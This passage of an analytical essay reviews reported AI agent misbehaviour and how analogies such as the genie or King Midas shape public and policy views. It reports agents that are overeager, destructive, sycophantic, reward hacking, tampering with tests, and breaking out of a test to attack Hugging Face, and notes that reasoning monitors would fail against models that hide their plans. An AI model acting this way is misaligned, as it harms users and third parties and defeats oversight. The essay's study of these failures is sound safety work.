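
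| Label | Share of the 3,607 | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 43.4% | 1,566 |
| Other misalignment | 43.1% | 1,555 |
| Destructive actions | 17.2% | 622 |
| Sycophancy | 9.1% | 328 |
| Unauthorised access | 6.6% | 237 |
| Reward hacking | 6.0% | 217 |

A LessWrong essay, also called *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, describes all of these as reward hacking, but the collectors' own classifier used that label for one in seventeen. Adding its separate labels for tampering with tests and faking measurements would bring the share to 9.7% at most. The collectors count overeagerness as reward hacking because they think it comes from training that rewarded finishing a task more than respecting limits. They may be right, but a user's complaint can't confirm it, because the user sees only what the agent did.

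The site describes its contents as "Reports, not verified events". Even if every report were accurate, they couldn't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents did without a complaint. To use two invented totals, there would be one complaint for every 2,800 or so tasks if the agents had done 10 million, and one for every 2.8 million if they had done 10 billion. People also rarely post about an agent that did what they asked, and GitHub attracts programmers, so coding agents probably appear more often than agents that book gym classes. The 43.4% is a share of complaints, not the chance that an agent will be overeager.

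The classifier rated 78.8% of the reports as negligible or minor, and 121 of them, or 3.4%, as severe. These figures can't be generalised either, because people may not report small annoyances and companies may not disclose serious damage.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases that METR selected because an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its authority and also used some deception. A curated list like this gives better evidence about each case, but it still doesn't show how often such incidents occur.

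According to a news report quoted in a reader's comment on "Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue", Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation. That is about one for every 47,000 runs, but the figure covers only security tests at one company and only the break-ins that the review detected.

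### The Genie coefficient

Schneier and Raghavan propose to fill this gap for ordinary agents with the Genie coefficient, a measure of how far agents stray from what their users mean. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. Their standard, borrowed from law, is whether the system did what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. People would have to judge this, and the tests would differ between fields such as medicine, finance and programming.

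Each task would include a tempting misreading or an unapproved shortcut. Testers might also give the same request in several situations that call for different responses. The agents would work in a sealed copy of a real system, with tools they could misuse and some tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Testers would run each model in several *harnesses*, the ordinary software that gives a model its tools and controls how freely it can act, to see which limits prevent misbehavior.

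The score would depend on the agent's worst behaviour rather than its best. This suits rare but serious faults, but the result would also depend on how long people test. An agent that misbehaves in 1 of every 100 runs on average has a 1% chance of being caught in one run and a 63% chance in 100 runs, so a fair comparison would need the same number of runs for every model.

Schneier and Raghavan would also weight each failure by the harm it would cause. Suppose that in 10,000 tasks, one agent makes 100 mistakes that cost £5 each, and another makes a single mistake that costs £50,000. The second agent fails less often but does a hundred times as much damage. Harms that can't be measured in money are harder to compare, and somebody would have to decide how a lost gym place compares with a leaked password. Usefulness would need a separate score, because an agent that refused every task would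 cause none of these failures.

One reader of Schneier's blog thought that a sealed copy of a real system was impractical, since OpenAI's agents had just escaped from a sealed test. Others wrote that an AI might recognise the test, and that lawyers would argue endlessly about what was reasonable. Another reader objected to the essay's suggestion that a user could be legally responsible only for the plain intent of a request. The reader replied that a builder who uses steel with a known rate of collapse can't excuse himself by saying he meant the bridge to stand.

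A commenter also pointed out that the proposal gives developers a new score to pursue. Schneier and Raghavan want companies to compete on it, so Goodhart's law applies to it too. The commenter thought the proposal might still be worthwhile, because people can choose a few measures more carefully than the huge number of goals they give to agents.

EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026) objects that the coefficient measures the wrong thing. The essay attributes surprising behaviour to giving an agent too much authority and not watching how the agent uses it. Someone who wants a scroll bar fixed could tell the agent to find the cause and propose the smallest repair, then approve the change before the agent makes it. A better test would count how often an agent takes a consequential step beyond its authority without asking. That is easier to judge than reasonableness, and it would have caught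 the cancelled gym booking, though not GPT-4o's flattery, which needed no authority. The two tests could be used together. The essay accepts that a model still has to fill in what people leave unsaid.

### Three readings of the same events

Zhu regards the Hugging Face attack as an extreme case of specification gaming, a problem that researchers foresaw as early as 1960. He notes that the agents sought access and resources as a means to their goal, rather than seeking power for its own sake. One of the three investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and OpenAI uses the same expression.

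Wiener's fear that a machine would finish before people understood what it was doing fits this case well. The agents set up their main message channel on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems by the 11th, but OpenAI did not link the attack to its own agents until the 20th. Hugging Face had stopped them a week before that, so people could still intervene. Wiener's warning about literal-minded machines, which he took from the tales, fits less well, for the reasons already given.

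In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, the economist Daron Acemoglu writes that companies use reinforcement learning to improve narrow measures such as user approval, engagement and the share of tasks completed. He suspects that each round adds an ability but distorts the model's behaviour elsewhere, which leaves a "brittle house of cards". He thinks the model in the Hugging Face incident may be like a car with an impressive engine whose steering and brakes don't work, while many people see it as a supercar with a mind of its own that wants to take the wheel. Acemoglu sees no compelling evidence that better-trained and better-monitored models would escape human control.

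His explanation fits GPT-4o's flattery very well. It also shares much with the reading he opposes, since both attribute the failure to systems pursuing an imperfect measure. But "brittle" is a strange word for agents that divided up their work and kept at it for days. He proposes simpler measures and models used for narrow purposes, but ExploitGym was already a narrow test with a very simple measure, and the agents found a way to produce the flags within hours. Using a model only for legal work could still limit the damage when it games a measure, which may be the better argument for his proposal.

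The incident can also be read as a series of ordinary faults in testing and security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs. One of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI also kept testing its models on 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of them had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

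OpenAI had systems that monitor models' written reasoning, but it didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and harness that ChatGPT's customers get, the models' tendency to attack its infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. This supports Schneier and Raghavan's view that the harness matters as much as the model. It also somewhat supports the argument from ordinary testing, because known precautions would have helped a great deal.

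Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. If a company fixed only its security, its models would still look for ways around it, and the company would depend on never leaving another gap.

### From present cases to future ones

The study of the 3,607 complaints argues that the damage so far has been small only because people give AI systems small jobs. It cites a forecast from the research firm Gartner that 40% of business applications will include AI agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% a year earlier. It predicts that the same faults will do more damage as agents take on more important work.

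This follows only if the faults stay about as common. Total harm depends on the number of tasks, the share that go wrong and the average harm per failure. Suppose agents do eight times as many tasks and each failure does ten times as much harm. Total harm is still eight times what it was if the failure rate drops to a tenth, and it falls by a fifth if the rate drops to a hundredth. An average like this is not very reassuring if a single failure could be catastrophic.

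In a 2023 article, *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, the philosopher Leonard Dung argued that some language models and game-playing agents were already misaligned. He inferred from their failures that misalignment can be hard to detect, predict and remedy, that it doesn't depend on one design or training method, that it tends to make systems less useful, and that machine learning produces it by default. Dung concluded that the risk grows with capability, because a more capable system can do more harm if it is misaligned and should also be harder to align.

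The later cases support parts of this. GPT-4o's flattery was hard to detect, and OpenAI's tests missed it, but it was easy to fix because the company still had the previous version. The flattery also didn't make the model less useful by the measures OpenAI was watching, since the trial users liked it. A developer who expects customers to reject a misaligned product could therefore be wrong. The claim about defaults is harder to assess from incidents that people noticed because something went wrong. The large differences between developers in laboratory tests are some evidence against it.

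Dung's second reason is more contested than the first. OpenAI reports that the cheats it finds have become more complex as its models have improved. Most are still simple shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a public website, but one agent found a previously unknown flaw in its testing interface and used it to copy the program it was supposed to recreate. In laboratory tests, however, some of the most capable models cheated least often.

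At least a fifth of the July agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed interest in falsifying the record of their actions, but they didn't seem interested in disguising their written reasoning, which made them easier to understand than they might have been. OpenAI's monitors depend on that reasoning, and would be much less useful with a model that could plan an attack without writing the plan down.

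## How audiences respond to the analogies

An analogy's soundness doesn't determine how persuasive it is, so its effect on audiences has to be studied separately. There is little evidence on this, because most studies look at how people see AI in general, or at which warnings they find persuasive, rather than at how they respond to comparisons with Midas, employees or evolution.

### What people already compare AI to

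Audiences already have their own comparisons for AI. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (*From tools to thieves*, 2025) asked almost 13,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and give a reason. They recruited about 1,000 people a month online, in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024, and the samples closely matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and education. After removing invalid answers, including 276 that looked too much like ChatGPT's, they had about 11,800 metaphors. Software grouped metaphors with similar meanings, and the researchers merged these groups by hand into 20.

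The most common comparisons were with a tool such as a calculator (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). The group labelled "genie" made up 4%, or 498 answers, but it also included wizards and fortune-tellers, so actual genies were rarer. One participant chose a genie because it "can create positive and negative things". But most people in this group wrote about how much AI can do, as if by magic, and on average their metaphors made AI sound friendly and competent. This is closer to the genie who serves Aladdin than to one who grants wishes too literally. A speaker who calls AI a genie as a warning may therefore remind some listeners of a helpful servant.

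The metaphors were modestly related to people's attitudes. Demographic details, the date and how much people used AI explained 12% of the variation in how much they trusted AI. Adding the 20 metaphors explained another 3%, and adding scores for how warm, competent and human-like each answer made AI sound explained another 6%. For willingness to adopt AI, the figures were 10%, 2% and 5%. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less.

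Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show cause and effect. Someone might distrust AI because they think of it as a thief, or call it a thief because they already distrust it. Everyone also answered the metaphor question first, which may have influenced their answers about trust.

### Experiments that change the comparison

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the comparison themselves. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale to what extent language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired.

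The average rating was 2.76 among people who saw the companion video and 2.40 among everyone else. The difference remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the video mentioned, so viewers were drawing conclusions of their own. The other two videos had no clear effect on these ratings. But people who saw the tool video trusted models' answers more than people who saw the companion video (4.77 versus 4.31). Nine months later, a second study of 604 people also found that the companion video raised the ratings. People in that study who saw the machine video were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves.

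Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, found almost no effect when they changed only the wording. They edited articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about topics such as who is to blame when AI causes harm and whether people might lose control of it. For 12 of the 13 measures, the combined results favoured the hypothesis that the two versions affect readers in much the same way, and the result for the other measure was inconclusive.

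Of the 815 participants, 97 read unedited articles about catastrophic risks instead. Afterwards they were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The results didn't show clearly whether they had become more worried about losing control of AI, the fear most of the analogies address. The finding about testing is also less secure than it looks, because participants answered different questions about it before and after reading, always in the same order. If the later questions invited more doubtful answers, confidence would have seemed to fall even if it hadn't changed.

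The results of the two experiments are compatible. Presenting a model as a companion makes a claim about what kind of thing it is, whereas a phrase like "how they think" may be too familiar for readers to notice. The experiments also measured different beliefs, and neither could show the effect of hearing the same comparison for years.

No published trial seems to test the effect of the wish tales on their own. A researcher could give people the same argument with King Midas, with an employee or with no analogy, then ask how worried they are and what they think would fix the problem. The second question is important because an analogy might raise concern while giving people the wrong idea about what to do.

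### Which warnings persuade

Some studies have compared whole arguments. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) presents arguments collected for a wiki run by the research group AI Impacts. One is that people will build highly competent systems that pursue goals, but won't work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare.

The two then polled the American public, as Grace describes in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. In the main round, about 500 people estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, then read one argument each and estimated again. The estimates rose by about 1.3% on average. About 65% of people didn't change their answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it.

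Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as people making catastrophic tools, raised the estimates most. Arguments about new agents, including the one about competent systems with incompatible goals, came next. The argument that experts are worried did worst. A reader suggested this was because it mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at, for example, 5%, and many participants had started with a higher figure. Grace calls the poll "small and scrappy". Only about 45 of the 500 people would have read each of the 11 arguments, so much of the ranking could be due to chance.

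The eleventh argument, a control, claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production, but the poll presented it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity. People rated it the third most compelling of the 11, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates. A high rating is therefore poor evidence that people have followed an argument. In an early round, listing counterarguments underneath was enough to reverse the arguments' effect, with 21 people lowering their estimates and only 7 raising them.

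Campaigners want to know what would make people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn at random from 18, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. The researchers, who work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigns, think films such as *The Terminator* help people imagine losing control of AI but also make the danger seem fictional. Their method only ranks messages against each other, so a message that came last could still persuade people.

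A real event may persuade people more than a film or an authority. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested scripts on focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who used dials to show their reactions as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. They now found risks plausible that had sounded like guesswork in the first round.

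Engagious calls the effect sizeable but gives no figures, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. Although the Hugging Face story was real, participants responded to it by mentioning *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot* and other science fiction, perhaps because the new script included an admission that AI risk sounds like Hollywood. In the first round, participants had supported six proposed policies, such as government testing and a duty to report incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners for those policies may not need to convince people of the risk of catastrophe first.

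People who choose to attend a talk on AI risk are a poor guide to how everyone else would respond. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who completed surveys before and after a Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The event included a talk and a conversation between two sides. Afterwards, the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development was 70%. But attendees may already have been worried, and nobody surveyed a similar group that stayed at home. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety concepts were the least concerned. Learning the arguments may have worried the others, or worried people may be more likely to look them up.

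### How a comparison suggests a remedy

Analogies can also affect policy by making some remedies seem natural. In *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review for the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas lists 55 comparisons and what each emphasises to policymakers. Calling AI a product suggests product safety law, which may miss risks that arise during development. Calling it an agent draws attention to incentives and incomplete contracts, and calling it an optimisation process draws attention to wrong targets and Goodhart's law. The list doesn't include a genie, and the closest entry, a supernatural entity, suggests a force beyond human understanding or control, which gives policymakers little idea of a remedy.

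Maas argues that comparisons matter at five stages, affecting what engineers try to build, what academics study, what governments discuss, how governments frame it, and how courts apply the law. For example, American law protects websites from liability for much of what their users post. A chatbot's developer might share some of that protection if courts treat the chatbot as a kind of search engine, but could be liable for false answers if they treat it as the author of what it says.

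The list sets out what each comparison seems to imply, but not how much it changes people's minds. A 2011 experiment cited in the review suggests that the effect can be real but limited. People who read about crime as a "beast" favoured tougher policing, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. But most of the "virus" group still preferred law-and-order measures.

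Suppose a bank's AI agent gives refunds to any customer who threatens to leave. If the bank's managers think of the agent as a genie, they will rewrite its instructions to say it must refund only what the bank owes. If they think of it as an employee, they will limit the refunds it can approve and have somebody check a sample of its decisions. If a regulator thinks of it as a drug, it will want the developer to prove in trials that the agent is safe before any bank can buy it. An article from the Rockefeller Foundation mentions "a Food and Drug Administration for AI" as a common proposal of this kind.

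Rewriting the instructions works if the agent misunderstood them, but may not help if training has given it a habit of pleasing whoever it is talking to. Supervision can catch the bad refunds whatever their cause, as long as the supervisor can keep up with the agent. But the employee comparison also suggests using bonuses and the threat of dismissal, which may have no effect on software.

The comparison with drugs is useful because it shows that an agent can be kept off the market without anyone knowing why it fails. But a pill can't tell that it is in a trial, and its maker doesn't replace it with a new version every few months. The comparison also implies that the trial is the safe stage. An experimental drug may harm the volunteers who take it, but OpenAI's agents attacked a company that had no part in their test.

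Other comparisons have consequences their users may not intend. Making Science Public (2024), a blog about the language of science, quotes a critic who says that rules modelled on those for nuclear weapons won't stop people from building powerful AI but will protect technology companies from competition.

Laws can also fail the way reward functions do. A legal definition is a proxy for what lawmakers want to control, and Maas warns that the two can diverge. For example, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned putting nuclear weapons in orbit, but the Soviet Union developed a system that could send them into space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit.

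### Criticism and defence

Critics say that analogies give machines human motives. A genie may be spiteful and an employee lazy, and a listener can attribute these traits to a system that has neither. Hou and colleagues cite the linguist Emily Bender's objection to the word "hallucination", which suggests that a model perceives things. According to *Language of algorithms* (2025), loose metaphors spread into politics as myths about AI's unlimited potential, its risks and its independence. The experiments partly support this criticism. The companion video led people to credit models with more of a mind, but rewriting articles in plainer language made little difference to people's views on the questions critics care about.

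Analogies can also make a system seem more obedient than it is. A listener who knows the wish tales may conclude that an AI system will follow any instruction that is clear enough, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not follow such instructions. None of the persuasion studies checked whether people formed this mistaken belief. The belief could matter more than a small change in how worried they are.

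Another complaint is that an analogy can replace an argument. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard, quoted in the LawAI review, warn that a comparison that achieves an immediate aim "may gloss over critical distinctions" in a technology. The poll with the argument about music shows that an audience's approval does little to prevent this.

Defenders reply that nobody can describe a new technology without comparing it to something. The Rockefeller Foundation article says that we "cannot help but think in metaphors" about AI, but warns that they can distract us from what is new. STOA (2021), a European Parliament research service, points out that people have explained the brain by comparing it in turn to hydraulics, telegraphs and computers. "Training", "reward" and "neural network" are comparisons too. Even a definition that sounds neutral can steer policy. Maas cites research showing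 that policymakers tend to define AI by its resemblance to human performance, while AI researchers more often define it by what it does technically. The policymakers' kind of definition may turn attention towards future threats.

This is a good reason not to ban analogies, but it doesn't excuse a bad one. Maas suggests asking which features a comparison brings out, which it hides, what other comparison would fit the same features, and what each would mean for regulation. He doesn't look for a single correct metaphor. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, similarly accepts that metaphors help people understand unfamiliar things, but recommends more precise language to show what they hide. Someone who explains AI with King Midas could immediately add that a trained system may also ignore a perfectly worded wish. It also seems that nobody has tested whether audiences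 would remember that caveat as well as the story.
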